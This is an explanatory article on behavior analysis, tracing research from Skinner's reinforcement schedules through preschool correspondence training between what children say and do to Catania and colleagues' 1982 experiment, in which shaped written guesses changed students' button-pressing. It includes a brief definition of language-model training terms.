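# Changing what people do by reinforcing what they say about it, from button-pressing experiments to language models

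## Reinforcement, rules and self-description: the ideas needed

Behavior analysis is a branch of psychology that explains what people and animals do by the consequences of their earlier actions. Many of its experiments use simple acts, such as a pigeon pecking a disk or a person pressing a button. Talking has consequences too, and since the 1960s some behavior analysts have asked whether rewarding what people say about an act changes the act itself. The question matters in practice when what people say is easier to influence than what they do, as is often the case for teachers and therapists.

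A student sits in front of two buttons and presses them to earn points worth money. From time to time the student stops to complete a written sentence about how to earn points with each button, and the experimenter awards points for the sentence too. On one button, fast pressing earns more than slow pressing, but the experimenter gives the most points for sentences close to "press slowly". The student comes to write "press slowly", then presses slowly, and so earns less from that button than fast pressing would. In *Instructed Versus Shaped Human Verbal Behavior*, Catania, Matthews and Shimoff (1982) found that what students wrote controlled how they pressed when the sentences were built up by awarding points, but only some of the time when students were told what to write. The result is odd because payoffs normally have a strong effect on how fast people and animals press.

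### Reinforcement, shaping and schedules

*Reinforcement* is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the standard demonstration in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (*American Scientist*, 1957). When a hungry pigeon pecks a plastic disk, a tray of grain comes within reach for about four seconds. A single delivery of grain raises the rate of pecking. If the experimenter then disconnects the tray, the rate falls to its old level or lower. Because reinforcement is defined only by its effect on behavior, points count as reinforcement for a student only if the student does more of whatever earned them.

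Often the response an experimenter wants never occurs, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Shaping* gets around this by reinforcing successive approximations until the target itself occurs. Parents do this when a child learns to repeat words. Skinner (1957) pointed out in *Verbal Behavior* that a young child's first attempts are often far from the word, and that a parent who held out for a good match would soon have no attempts to reward. Catania (2016), in the lecture slides *The ABC's of Verbal Behavior*, warns against giving too few or too many reinforcers and adds that each must depend on movement toward the target. With written sentences, an experimenter might begin by reinforcing any mention of speed, then only sentences that mention a moderate speed, and finally only "press slowly".

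Few acts are reinforced every time. A *schedule* is the rule that determines which responses are reinforced, based on either their number or their timing. Piece-rate factory pay and slot machines both depend on a count, but on a slot machine the number of plays between wins varies. Schedules based on counts can sustain a great deal of effort. One pigeon in Skinner's article had been getting grain once every 900 pecks. After the grain was disconnected, it pecked 73,000 times in the next four and a half hours.

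*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) defines the two schedules used in the button experiments. On a *random-ratio* schedule, every press has the same probability, *q*, of producing a reward. On a *random-interval* schedule, the equipment makes a reward available with a fixed probability, *r*, in each second, and the next press collects it. A press therefore produces a reward only if enough time has passed for one to become available.

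A person who makes *b* presses per second on the random-ratio button earns *qb* rewards per second, so earnings rise in proportion to speed. On the random-interval button, the person waits an average of 1/*r* seconds for a reward to become available, then, if the presses come at irregular moments, an average of 1/*b* seconds more for the next press to collect it. Earnings are therefore 1/(1/*r* + 1/*b*) rewards per second, which stays below *r* however fast the person presses. With *q* at 1 in 20 and *r* at 1 in 20 per second, the two buttons compare as follows.

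| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, random ratio | Rewards per minute, random interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 120 | 6.0 | 2.9 |

Going from 60 to 120 presses a minute doubles the earnings on the ratio button but adds only about 2 percent on the interval button.

Ratio schedules usually produce faster pressing, but the total number of rewards cannot be the only reason, because the difference remains when both schedules deliver rewards equally often. Skinner's American Scientist article attributes the difference to the effect of pausing on the chance of a reward. When a timer controls the rewards, that chance grows during a pause. On the interval button in the table, a press has a 5 percent chance of being rewarded after a one-second pause, 40 percent after ten seconds and 79 percent after thirty, so the schedule reinforces waiting. On the ratio button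 the chance is 5 percent however long the person waits. Skinner and his collaborator Charles Ferster tested this explanation with a pigeon on an interval schedule. Pecking slowed immediately when they rewarded only pecks that followed a three-second pause, and sped up immediately when they rewarded only pecks within rapid bursts.

Pérez and colleagues tested the same explanation more strictly, with 36 rats. One group pressed a lever on a random-ratio schedule, and the experimenters matched the other groups' rate of reward to theirs. Rats on an ordinary random-interval schedule pressed more slowly than the ratio group, although they received rewards about as often (1.6 a minute against 1.8). A third group worked on a modified interval schedule, in which the chance of reward depended on the rat's average pace over the last 50 gaps between presses, so one long pause barely improved the odds.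 These rats pressed faster than those on the ordinary interval schedule, as expected if rewarding long pauses slows pressing. That may not be the whole cause, because in an earlier experiment, in which rats pulled a chain instead of pressing a lever, they still responded somewhat faster on ratio schedules than on the modified interval schedule.

The student's pressing rates on the two buttons therefore help show what controls the pressing. If the payoffs control it, the student should press fast on the ratio button and more slowly on the interval button. If the student does the reverse, something else must be influencing the pressing, most likely a rule.

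### Behavior that follows a rule

A driver may brake gently on ice because hard braking has ended in skids, or because a driving instructor said to. Skinner called the first kind of behavior *contingency-shaped* and the second *rule-governed*. A contingency is the relation between an act and its consequences. A passenger could not tell from the braking which kind it was.

Skinner thought that rules affect what people do only because acting on such statements has been reinforced in the past. "A rule is simply an object in the environment," he wrote in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (Chapter 6, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). In an example from his book on verbal behavior, people come to the table when a cook calls "Dinner!" because coming when called has led to a meal. The reinforcement that maintains rule-following may, however, have little to do with the task at hand. Catania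 treats instruction-following as a single broad class of behavior maintained by social consequences, as obedience to orders is in the military. The reinforcement for a particular act can conflict with these social consequences, and either may prevail. Experimenters often see people keep following instructions after the consequences of the task have changed.

This is a problem for researchers who study human behavior by explaining the equipment to volunteers. The explanation saves hours of trial and error, and the volunteers' pressing may look just like pressing shaped by the payoffs. Later in the same chapter, Skinner warned that its causes are still different, so it may respond differently when something else changes, such as the dose of a drug. If a student presses slowly on an interval button, either the payoff or the rule "press slowly" could be the reason. To find out which, the experimenter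 has to change one of them and see whether the pressing changes.

### Statements are behavior too

The sentence "press slowly" is a rule, but writing it is also an act that its consequences can shape. *Antecedents and Consequences of Words* notes that these consequences are usually social, such as another person's reaction, and Catania's slides add that they can alter the meaning of what someone says as well as its sound. Catania also argues that talk is more likely than most human behavior to depend on its immediate consequences, and less likely to follow rules. Everyday language has few words for what makes us say things, so we seldom form rules about it. If he is right, payment may change the student's statements without the student ever putting into words why they changed.

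A changed statement could then affect action because speakers also hear themselves. In Skinner's example, a person told to move to the right may do so more accurately by first repeating "to the right". Someone who writes "press slowly" has likewise stated a rule for their next presses. Researchers call this a *self-generated rule* when the person produces the statement instead of receiving it from someone else. The term fits the student's sentence only loosely, since the experimenter largely shaped that sentence by awarding points for it.

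Words and deeds can thus each arise through shaping or through instruction, which gives four arrangements.

| | Shape the deed | Instruct the deed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the words | Points go to sentences that come closer to a target, and a schedule pays for presses | Points go to sentences that come closer to a target, and the experimenter tells the student how to press |
| Instruct the words | The experimenter tells the student what to write, and a schedule pays for presses | The experimenter tells the student both what to write and how to press |

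The left-hand column matters most for the question of whether what people say changes what they do. There the payoffs for pressing still apply, so what the student writes has to outweigh their effect to change the pressing. If the experimenter also tells the student how to press, that instruction alone could explain the pressing, whatever the student has written.

Agreement between what students write and how they press does not show that the words caused the pressing. A student who happened to press slowly might write "press slowly" as a description of what they were already doing. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by shaping what students write toward a way of pressing that the payoffs do not favor, then checking whether their pressing changes to match.

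### Tact and mand

Skinner named two kinds of control over such a sentence. A *tact* is a statement controlled by what it describes. A child says "doll" when a doll is present and gets a general reward such as approval, whether or not the child wants the doll. A *mand* is a statement controlled by what it obtains. "Candy!" tends to produce candy, and a child who has gone without candy is more likely to say it. The listener therefore learns about the world from a tact and about the speaker's state from a mand. Skinner stressed that the wording does not determine which kind a statement is. "I'm thirsty" reads like a description, but people often say it to get a drink because "Water!" is less likely to succeed.

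It is not always clear whether a guess is a tact. When someone calls heads or tails, the way the coin will land cannot influence the call, so Skinner did not count the call as a tact. But when a listener guesses the composer of an unfamiliar piece, something in the music may be guiding the answer even if the listener cannot identify it, and to that extent Skinner counted the guess as a tact.

Likewise, the student's "press slowly" is a tact to the extent that experience with the button controls it. Once the experimenter awards points for the phrase regardless of how the button works, the phrase depends on the points and becomes more like a mand. It is not a textbook mand like "Candy!", which names its own reward, because the points are exchanged for money, which buys many things. In Skinner's account, such general-purpose rewards teach people to describe things accurately, because teachers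 and parents give them when the words fit the object. Points can do the same for a student's sentences about a button, but they can just as well produce a false description if the experimenter awards them for the wrong words.

Researchers now ask a similar question about *language models*, computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write by repeating that prediction. A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train a model further on examples of the output they want, so that it produces similar output. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more likely.

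## 1961 to 1982: from rewarding talk to rewarding the match between word and deed

The button experiment came after two decades of work, mostly with young children. The early experimenters hoped that rewarding a child for talking about an act would lead the child to do it. The psychologist O. Ivar Lovaas tried this with aggression in *Interaction between Verbal and Nonverbal Behavior* (1961). He reinforced some children for hostile remarks to a doll and others for remarks that were not hostile. The children could also work a toy that made one doll hit another, and those reinforced for hostile talk used it more. In 1964 Lovaas reinforced children's talk about particular foods and reported that this could increase how much of those foods they ate. James Sherman, also in 1964, reinforced what children said about an activity and measured the activity itself.

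Gerald Brodsky got a less encouraging result in 1967 with two socially withdrawn residents of an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. He reinforced one for statements about being sociable, and she made more of them but became no more sociable. He reinforced the other for sociable acts, and both her acts and her talk about them increased. Two people are too few to settle much, and mixing with others is much harder than working a toy, which takes a single movement, because it depends partly on how they respond. Still, Brodsky's result raised the possibility that reinforcement could change what people say about an action without changing the action itself.

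### A snack for any report, then only for true ones

*Developing Correspondence between the Non-verbal and Verbal Behavior of Preschool Children* (Risley and Hart, 1968) reported the preschool experiment that set the pattern for later work. Risley and Hart worked with twelve four- and five-year-olds from poor families, in two groups of six. They chose materials that the children seldom touched during free play, such as blocks or paints. After free play the children sat in a circle and an adult asked what they had played with. At first, according to *Using Arbitrary Stimuli to Teach Say-Do Correspondence to Children with Autism* (DiCola and Clayton, 2017), the adults gave approval for whatever the children said.

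The adults then began giving a snack at the end of the day to children who reported using one particular material. They prompted the report at first and gave the snack whether or not it was true. Risley and Hart labeled this procedure A, and researchers now call it *reinforcement of content*, because only the content of the statement matters. More children said they had used the material, but their use of it changed little or not at all. This is not surprising, since a child could ignore the material all morning and still earn the snack by claiming to have used it.

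Under procedure B, or *reinforcement of correspondence*, a child got the snack only for a report that matched what the child had done earlier that day. In one of the two groups, all six children began using the material. Risley and Hart then repeated both procedures with this group, using a series of other materials. By the end, giving snacks for any report of using another material, true or false, was enough to increase its use significantly without procedure B.

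The timing makes this result more striking. The child reported after playing, so a snack for Monday's report could not change what the child had done on Monday. The next chance to use the blocks came on Tuesday, at least 22 hours later, and no adult was offering a snack when the child chose a toy.

Risley and Hart used a *multiple-baseline* design to guard against the possibility that the children were just growing fonder of blocks. In this design, the experimenter introduces the same procedure at different times for different groups or different acts. If use of each material rises only when its own procedure starts, growing older or settling into the classroom is an unlikely cause. The design is useful when there are few children, although in a group of six each child accounts for nearly 17 percentage points of any group figure.

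When the adults began rewarding only true reports, the other group of six children claimed less often to have used the material, until their claims matched the occasional days on which they had. They did not use it more than before.

A made-up week shows how the rule permits this. Suppose a child already plays with blocks on one day in five.

| What the child does over five days | Snacks if any report counts | Snacks if only true reports count |
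|---|---|---|
| Claims to have used the blocks every day, uses them once | 5 | 1 |
| Claims it only on the day of use | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the blocks every day, never mentions them | 0 | 0 |
| Uses them every day and reports it every day | 5 | 5 |

Once only true reports earn snacks, a child loses nothing by giving up the four false claims, and claims that earn nothing tend to fade. The child could earn four more snacks by playing with the blocks every day, but that reward can't have any effect until the child plays with them on at least one extra day and reports it. A child who has stopped mentioning blocks may never find this out, because play without a report earns nothing. This fits Risley and Hart's conclusion, from further work with the group, that keeping reports frequent seemed to be crucial to getting the children's actions to match them.

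### Control by words may need its own training

Skinner thought people follow rules only because doing so has been reinforced before. That would explain why procedure A failed at the start and worked at the end. A four-year-old who says "I played with the blocks" for a snack may have no such history with that kind of sentence, and procedure B provides it. After several materials, the children had often earned snacks when their statements matched their play, and a statement about a new material could then affect what they did with it. Children may therefore act on their own words only if other people have taught them to.

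That would be useful to a teacher, who can hear children's reports in a few minutes but would struggle to check what every child does all morning. In a 1977 review of ways to make trained behavior carry over to new places and times, Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer included correspondence training, reasoning that children can use language wherever they go. They worried that it might work poorly for people with intellectual disabilities or delayed language.

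But the final result with procedure A may have a less interesting explanation. A child who has repeatedly lost snacks for making false reports can learn that false reports earn snacks again only by making another one. If the child keeps playing and reporting truthfully, every report earns a snack, just as under procedure B. On this explanation, the children were still responding to the old requirement, and their behavior should weaken if they discovered that it no longer applied.

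In 1985, Ruth Baer and colleagues reported rewarding a four-year-old girl for statements alone. The act she spoke of increased, stayed up for twelve days, and then fell to zero. When they required a match between word and deed, the act recovered immediately, and afterwards reward for statements alone was enough to change three acts they had not trained. We would expect the long decline if the girl gradually learned that she did not have to do what she said. But reward for talk worked for a while before the experimenters gave her any training in correspondence, which complicates the claim that children need such training first. She may have learned at home or elsewhere that adults expect people to keep their word.

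In a 1986 study of three four-year-olds, David Guevremont and colleagues found that rewarding the children's statements changed what they did only after the researchers had rewarded the match between what the children said and what they did. The effect then spread to other things they did at school, but not to what they did at home.

### Promise first, or report afterwards

Risley and Hart had the children play first and talk later, an order known as *do-say*. In the reverse order, *say-do*, a child first states a plan, such as "I will play with the blocks", then gets the chance to play, and earns the reward only by following the plan. Say-do seems closer to what people usually mean by self-control, since the words come before the deed and could guide it.

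Israel and O'Leary (1973), in *Developing Correspondence between Children's Words and Deeds*, compared say-do and do-say training with sixteen four-year-olds from Head Start, a US preschool program for low-income families. Like the earlier experimenters, they chose toys and materials that the children rarely used. Rewarding talk alone again failed to increase talk and action together. When the reward depended on both, saying first produced more agreement between words and deeds than doing first. The do-say order produced high agreement only in children who had already had say-do training. In a second experiment, Israel and O'Leary left out part of the training procedure, and say-do again produced more agreement. They suggested that the results might help explain how children develop verbal control over their own behavior.

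Allen Israel (1973) trained six Head Start children in the do-say order and then switched them to say-do. They had learned to match word and deed with untrained materials in the do-say order, but the skill did not carry over to say-do. Taken with the results from the sixteen children above, this suggests that practice in keeping promises helps children report truthfully more than practice in truthful reporting helps them keep promises. That may be because a promise gives the child something to do afterwards and a report does not. With so few children, the evidence for this difference is tentative. Paul Karoly and Mary Dirks (1977) compared the two orders with twelve children at an inner-city church preschool, using tasks meant to test tolerance instead of toy choice. They too found that the children changed only when reward depended on the match, and that those who spoke first did better.

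Say-do and do-say training differed in timing as well as order. In say-do training, the child speaks, plays a short time later and then collects the reward. In do-say training, the reward for today's report can affect only the next opportunity to play, usually the following day. Do-say training could equally be described as say-do training with an overnight gap between speaking and playing. The advantage of speaking first might therefore come from the shorter gap.

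In Israel's 1973 study and in Karoly and Dirks's, the experimenters also put a snack in the child's cup as soon as the child stated the plan, but the child could eat it only after carrying out the plan. Seeing the snack may have reminded the child what to do, whatever the child had just said, so it may explain part of the effect that seemed to come from the promise.

The do-say order can also work without say-do training. With this order, all six children in one of the two groups in the original snack experiment came to use the material without any practice in making promises. The children went through one material after another, which may have made up for the less favorable order.

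### Does rewarding talk first help at all?

Most experimenters had first rewarded any statement, then only those that matched what the children did. The first phase might have prepared the children for the second by making the statement frequent. The group whose reports had dwindled in 1968 was some evidence for this.

Israel and Brown (1977), in *Correspondence Training, Prior Verbal Training, and Control of Nonverbal Behavior*, tested this with sixteen Head Start children, who averaged about four years and eight months old. Half had a baseline period, then reward for the statement alone, then reward for the match, then reward for the statement alone again. The other half skipped the first talk-only phase. The results were essentially the same for both groups. The children used the target toy only while reward depended on the match, and they went on to match word and deed with a toy that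 had not been used in training.

They suggested treating the talk-only phase, in which children were rewarded for what they said even if it was false, as a control condition. It lets an experimenter check that what children say does not yet govern what they do before trying to establish that link, but it is not a necessary first step. With eight children in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from this phase. The result also does not contradict the earlier finding that frequent reports matter, because an adult can keep statements frequent by prompting them during the matching phase.

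### Sharing, praising and what the reward was for

In *Correspondence between Saying and Doing*, Ann Rogers-Warren and Donald Baer (1976) shifted the focus from toys to how children treat one another. They worked with 32 children of about four, in five small groups at a university's laboratory preschool. Adults showed the children how to share and praise one another, and then rewarded them for reporting that they had done so.

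In the first of three experiments, the adults began by rewarding any report, true or not. Reports of sharing increased promptly, and reports of praising did too once the adults rewarded them. Sharing and praising did not increase until the adults rewarded only true reports. An adult had modeled sharing from the start, so seeing sharing and being rewarded for reporting it were not enough, even together, to increase it.

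In their second experiment, Rogers-Warren and Baer skipped the rewards for untrue reports and went straight from observing the children to rewarding true reports. Sharing and general praise still increased. This agrees with the result Israel and Brown published a year later and extends it to acts that involve other children. Sharing also increased in a setting where the adults had done no training. The third experiment used the same methods to increase more specific praise. In that case both the report and the deed were verbal, because the children had to praise a classmate and later tell an adult, truthfully, that they had done so.

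The results were group averages, so they do not show how closely each child's words matched that child's actions. Reports of sharing and actual sharing could rise together even if some children claimed to share but didn't, while others shared without saying so. At least some children must have both shared and reported it, because the adults rewarded only true reports.

Rogers-Warren and Baer also raised a more basic worry, that sharing might have increased just as much if nobody had asked the children to report anything. When a snack depends on a true report of sharing, a child gets it only on days when the child has shared, so the snack reinforces sharing directly. Every experiment that rewarded the match had this problem, whichever order it used. To rule it out, an experimenter would need to reward the deed alone and see whether adding the statement made a further difference, as Deacon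 and Konarski (1987), in *Correspondence training*, and others later did.

The worry applies less easily to the end of the 1968 experiment. The adults gave snacks for any report about a new material, whether or not the child had used it, and use still rose. Reinforcing the deed could explain this only if its effect had spread from the earlier materials to the new one, which is possible. The children could tell from the adults' prompts and daily interest in a particular toy which toy mattered, and they had learned over several rounds that playing with such a toy led to a snack. A child could therefore have acted on the adults' interest without being guided by his or her own words.

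Practical successes from these years leave the same question open. Jack Jewett and Hewitt Clark (1979) taught four preschoolers at school to make conversation at family meals, and the children consistently raised the practiced topics at home. The training included rehearsal, role play and feedback, any of which could have helped. Keith Ballard and colleagues (1981) used a say-do procedure with two socially withdrawn girls aged six and seven. The girls' contact with other children increased, although scores on a scale of play were inconclusive. Brodsky had failed to get this sort of change by rewarding statements but had succeeded by rewarding sociable behavior directly, and the girls' reward depended on sociable behavior as well as on talk about it.

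Thomas Whitman and colleagues (1982) came closest to removing speech from the procedure. Their eight pupils were aged nine to twelve and had mild or moderate intellectual disabilities. In two experiments, pupils said they would stay in their seats or sit properly, and adults rewarded them for doing what they had said. The adults also gave demonstrations and commented in detail on any errors. In a third experiment, two pupils who could not speak acted out paying attention to their work instead of promising to do it. All the pupils improved substantially once reward depended on doing what they had said or acted out. Those trained in posture and attention also completed more work, though not more accurately.

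This result partly answered the worry that correspondence training would be of little use to people with limited language. It also weakened the argument that children change because they give themselves spoken instructions. The experiment shows that what comes before the deed need not be verbal, but it doesn't show that a prior statement is useless, since acting out a task can also prepare a child for it.

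### Saying and doing as one chain

By 1982, some researchers had started to question the division between word and deed on which correspondence training rested. That year, Freddy Paniagua and Donald Baer published *The Analysis of Correspondence Training as a Chain Reinforceable at Any Point*. In behavior analysis, a *chain* is a series of acts in which each step cues the next, such as taking out a key, unlocking a door and walking in. In correspondence training, a child might promise to play with blocks, walk to the block area, take the box off the shelf, play, and later report having played. On this view, the promise is an early link in the chain, and the experimenter can choose which link to reward.

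Paniagua and Baer worked with eight children at a university preschool and varied when in the chain they gave the reward. They measured how much of the play period each child spent on the target activity. Four of the arrangements differ as follows.

| Where the reward comes in | What the adult does |
|---|---|
| Promise alone | Rewards the child for stating the plan |
| Report alone | Rewards the child for saying afterwards that he or she did it |
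| Promise, with the reward held back | Puts the reward in view after the promise and hands it over only if the child does as promised |
| Steps on the way, with the reward held back | Gives the child something to exchange for steps such as fetching the blocks, and makes the exchange only if the child does as promised |

The two arrangements that held the reward back consistently produced more of the target activity than rewarding promises or reports alone. When an adult rewards the promise alone, the child has earned everything before play begins. When the adult sets a snack in view, the promise still has an immediate consequence, but the child must finish the chain to get the snack. Marking the intermediate steps has a similar effect, since fetching the box of blocks brings the child most of the way to playing with them.

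This helps explain why the snack in the cup might have mattered in the comparisons of say-do and do-say training. It also suggests another reason the promise seemed to work. In a chain, a promise may come to lead to play because the two have regularly occurred together on the way to a reward, much as picking up a key leads to unlocking a door. The child need not be obeying an instruction contained in the promise. A child trained like this might keep a promise about blocks without having learned anything general about keeping promises. To find out whether the child has learned something more general, researchers have to look at acts the adults never rewarded, as in the tests with new materials and untrained toys.

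## 1982: shaped guesses overrode the payoffs for pressing

In most of the preschool experiments, children changed how they played only when the reward depended on the play as well as the talk. Catania and colleagues changed how college students pressed buttons by rewarding only certain sentences about the buttons. Pressing also earned points, but the points for a sentence never depended on how the student pressed. The experiment grew out of a problem that two of the three experimenters had encountered in research for the US Army.

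### Instructions that outlast their usefulness

The Army wanted training that would leave soldiers able to adapt, but *Instructional Influence on Human Performance* (Shimoff and Matthews, 1980) warned that teaching by instruction could make them less flexible. Instructions help when a task is too complicated to learn by trial and error, when mistakes are dangerous, or when the task itself gives a trainee little reason to do it, as with military protocol. People go on following instructions even when the task doesn't reward them, which is useful for protocol but a handicap for a soldier who learned to assemble a weapon in a classroom and has to do it differently in battle.

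Behavior is *sensitive* to its payoffs if it changes when they change. When adults press buttons for points, their pressing is often insensitive. In Harold Weiner's 1969 experiment, people kept pressing at the same rate after the payoff switched from depending on the number of presses (a ratio schedule) to depending on a timer (an interval schedule). One possible reason is that experimenters usually tell people to press, whereas they shape pressing in animals. In 1977, Matthews, Shimoff, Catania and a colleague instead shaped the pressing of human volunteers, who pressed faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules.

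### Two buttons, one speed

The 1977 experiment compared one person with another. Shimoff and Matthews wanted to follow the difference minute by minute in a single person, so they built a console with two large red buttons. The working button alternated every 60 seconds for 50 minutes, and a light showed which one it was. Behavior analysts call this a *multiple schedule*, in which two or more schedules alternate, each with its own signal. The left button had a random-ratio schedule, in which each press had a 1 in 20 chance of earning a point. The right button had a random-interval schedule, with a new point every 20 seconds on average.

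They shaped the pressing of seven students. One pressed faster on the ratio button within the first session, and another did so in the third. A third student showed some sign of a difference, but only after 40 minutes in which the interval button had paid nothing. The other four never pressed faster on the ratio button, and one of them pressed it more slowly. Three more students, who had started from instructions, pressed both buttons at much the same speed through four sessions. Shimoff and Matthews concluded that there was no evidence of sensitivity. That is too strong, given the first two students, but the payoffs did not get seven of the ten students to press faster on the ratio button.

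This was puzzling because similar schedules had worked in 1977. Shimoff and Matthews suspected that the students were giving themselves instructions. Someone who thinks "keep pressing" has a rule that applies to both buttons but doesn't specify a speed for either. They admitted that this explanation was speculative and devised after seeing the results, so they asked the next students to write down what they thought.

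### Collecting guesses without paying for them

Seven students took part in the follow-up experiment. After every ten minutes of pressing, they spent two minutes writing guesses about what made each button produce points. No points depended on the guesses. The experimenters had shaped the pressing of Students 1 to 3 and had instructed Students 4 to 7. Students 1 to 3 began guessing in their second session. For some students, the experimenters temporarily deducted a point for every fiftieth press.

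| Student | Written guesses | Pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct about both buttons | Faster on the ratio button, but only from the third session |
| 2 | About ways of pressing and the position of the earphones | No consistent difference |
| 3 | About the number of presses per point | No difference |
| 4 | Correct in the third session about which button paid more | Faster on the ratio button in the fourth session |
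| 5 | Wrong for four sessions, then correct soon after the fine began | Different speeds once the fine began, and still different after it ended |
| 6 | Correct only in the session after the fine ended, and from then on | Different speeds under the fine and again a session later, then nearly equal |
| 7 | Correct throughout | Different speeds at first, then equal except under the fine |

Students 1 and 4 wrote correct guesses before their pressing changed, as we would expect if the words were guiding the pressing. But Students 6 and 7 at times described the payoffs correctly while pressing the two buttons alike, so a correct description was not enough to make them press differently. Shimoff and Matthews warned the Army that trainees might learn to talk accurately about a task and still perform it inefficiently.

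The fine had more effect because it gave students a good reason to press one button fast and the other slowly, which the original payoffs had not done. By a rough calculation, a student who makes 100 presses a minute on the interval button earns about 2.9 points a minute without the fine, and one who makes 20 earns about 2.6, so the slower student gives up a few tenths of a point and gains only rest. With the fine, the fast student keeps only 0.9 points a minute and the slow one keeps 2.2, and the best speed is about 18 presses a minute. On the ratio button, the fast student still does better after the fine, with 3.0 points a minute against 0.6.

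### Paying for the sentence

In the follow-up experiment, the experimenters could only observe whether guesses and pressing went together. Two years later Catania and colleagues, again with Army funding, deliberately changed the guesses. They kept the 1 in 20 chance on the ratio button but made points available twice as often on the interval button, every ten seconds on average. The ratio schedule was usually on the left. Each button was in use for a minute and a half, with a blue light above it.

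The student then stopped pressing and completed six sentences such as "The way to earn points with the left button is to …". In the main condition, the experimenters scored each sentence from 0 to 3 points by how close it came to a target, such as "press fast" for the left button. These points were worth money, like the points for pressing. After the guess sheet, the buttons came back on and the cycle began again.

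The scores did not depend on how the student had just pressed the buttons. Under the preschool rule of rewarding only true reports, a child had to play with the blocks to get the snack. Here a student could write "press slowly", press as fast as possible and still get full points for the sentence, so any effect on pressing had to come from something other than the scoring rule.

### What it cost to press as written

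The formulas given earlier for the two schedules show how much pressing speed affected earnings. Suppose 100 presses a minute counts as fast and 20 as slow. On the ratio button, a fast student makes 150 presses in 90 seconds and earns 7.5 points on average, while a slow student makes 30 presses and earns 1.5. On the interval button, a point takes an average of 10 seconds to become available. The fast student then takes about 0.6 seconds to collect it and earns about 8.5 points in 90 seconds, while the slow student takes about 3 seconds and earns about 6.9.

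A perfect guess sheet adds 18 points, no matter which speeds the experimenters want the student to write down. The table shows average earnings for one full cycle, assuming the student always writes the sentences that earn the most.

| How the student presses | Ratio button | Interval button | Guess sheet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on both | 7.5 | 8.5 | 18 | 34.0 |
| Fast on ratio, slow on interval | 7.5 | 6.9 | 18 | 32.4 |
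| Slow on ratio, fast on interval | 1.5 | 8.5 | 18 | 28.0 |
| Slow on both | 1.5 | 6.9 | 18 | 26.4 |

A student who writes "press slowly" for the ratio button and then does so gives up 6 points per cycle, four fifths of what the student could have earned from that button. The loss would be easy to notice, because about one turn in five on the ratio button would end without a point, whereas a student who pressed fast would almost never have such a turn.

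On the interval button, the choice of speed matters much less. Fast pressing earns 1.6 more points for 120 extra presses, or about 76 presses per extra point, compared with 20 on the ratio button. The total for a turn would often vary by two or three points by chance. A student trying both speeds would need roughly twenty turns at each, an hour in total on that button, to see the difference in earnings clearly.

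Pressing fast on both buttons thus earns the most points. Slow pressing is typical of interval schedules, but it has no advantage in points. A student who obeys the shaped sentence "press slowly" for the interval button loses little and gets some rest. Obeying the same sentence for the ratio button is much better evidence that the words influenced the pressing.

### Shaped sentences, unshaped sentences and dictated ones

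The experimenters tried to shape the guesses of 18 students. Eight came to write different speeds for the two buttons, and they pressed accordingly, even when their guesses were slow for the ratio button and fast for the interval button, the opposite of what these schedules usually produce.

Catania and colleagues then gave seven of the eight students points for the opposite sentences. Each time, the students' guesses reversed, and so did their pressing. These reversals are the best evidence in the experiment, because a student who had only been describing a habit would have had no reason to change it when different sentences began to earn points. Tiredness cannot explain the reversals either, because it would slow pressing on both buttons, and here pressing sped up on one and slowed down on the other. If each student's pressing had been equally likely to go either way, a single reversal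 in the right direction by all seven would happen by chance about once in 128 tries.

The reversals also make it less likely that students pressed slowly on the ratio button because they had never found out what fast pressing earned there. Shimoff and Matthews had suggested in the Army research that people following an instruction may never encounter the payoffs that would change their behavior. But a student whose guesses had reversed had pressed the same button both slowly and fast. At the speeds in the table, the student would have seen earnings on it move between about 1.5 and 7.5 points a turn.

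Shaping failed with the other ten students, and what they wrote rarely matched how they pressed. Shaping works only if a student sometimes writes something the experimenter can reward. A student who keeps writing about the earphones, as one did in the Army research, offers no mention of speed to reward.

Eight more students received points for their guesses regardless of content. Their guesses and pressing rarely corresponded either, so writing guesses about the buttons and earning points for them was not enough to make the two match. But this comparison does not settle whether shaping made the difference, because a guess that doesn't mention speed cannot match any speed of pressing, and students are less likely to mention speed if nobody rewards them for it. To test that, we would want a comparison group that wrote "press slowly" just as often without having been shaped to write it.

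A third group of ten students came closer to that, because the experimenters told them from the start what to write, for example "press slowly" for the left button. Some of them pressed the way they had written, but in others the pressing was unrelated to the writing.

Student 27's pressing influenced the guesses, rather than the other way around. Agreement between the two would not alone have shown this, so the experimenters changed one thing at a time. They could change the guesses and watch the pressing, tell the student how fast to press and watch the guesses, or swap the schedules between the buttons and watch both. If the guesses change after the pressing does, the student is describing the pressing, and the guesses are closer to tacts than to rules.

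The contrast between shaped and instructed guesses gave the paper its title, but the two groups are not quite comparable. The finding that shaped guesses controlled pressing is based on the eight students whose guesses could be shaped, while the instructed group includes everyone who could copy out a sentence. If students who readily go along with what an experimenter seems to want are also the ones whose guesses are easy to shape, the shaping procedure would have selected them, and the instructed group would have mixed them with everyone else. Control by words would then look more consistent after shaping even if shaping added nothing. Giving both procedures to the same students, in different orders, would help to settle this.

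### Did rewarding words work better than rewarding deeds?

The experiment gives some support to the idea that people change more readily when we reinforce what they say than when we reinforce what they do. In the Army research, payoffs for pressing had rarely produced different speeds on the two buttons, even over several sessions. Points for sentences produced different speeds in eight students, and could then reverse the difference despite the payoffs. For those eight, changing the words was the more effective way to change the pressing.

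The claim is too strong as a generalization, because shaping the words failed with 10 of the 18 students. Catania and colleagues also excluded some data, and with so few students, a few more successes or failures would noticeably change the proportion.

The payoffs for pressing were also small compared with those for the sentences. In the table above, a student could gain 18 points per cycle by changing worthless sentences into perfect ones, but only 6 by changing speed on the ratio button and less than 2 on the interval button. A person read each sentence and gave partial credit for getting closer to the target. The equipment awarded points for individual presses, mostly by chance, with no credit for getting closer to a particular speed, so students had to discover for themselves whether speed mattered.

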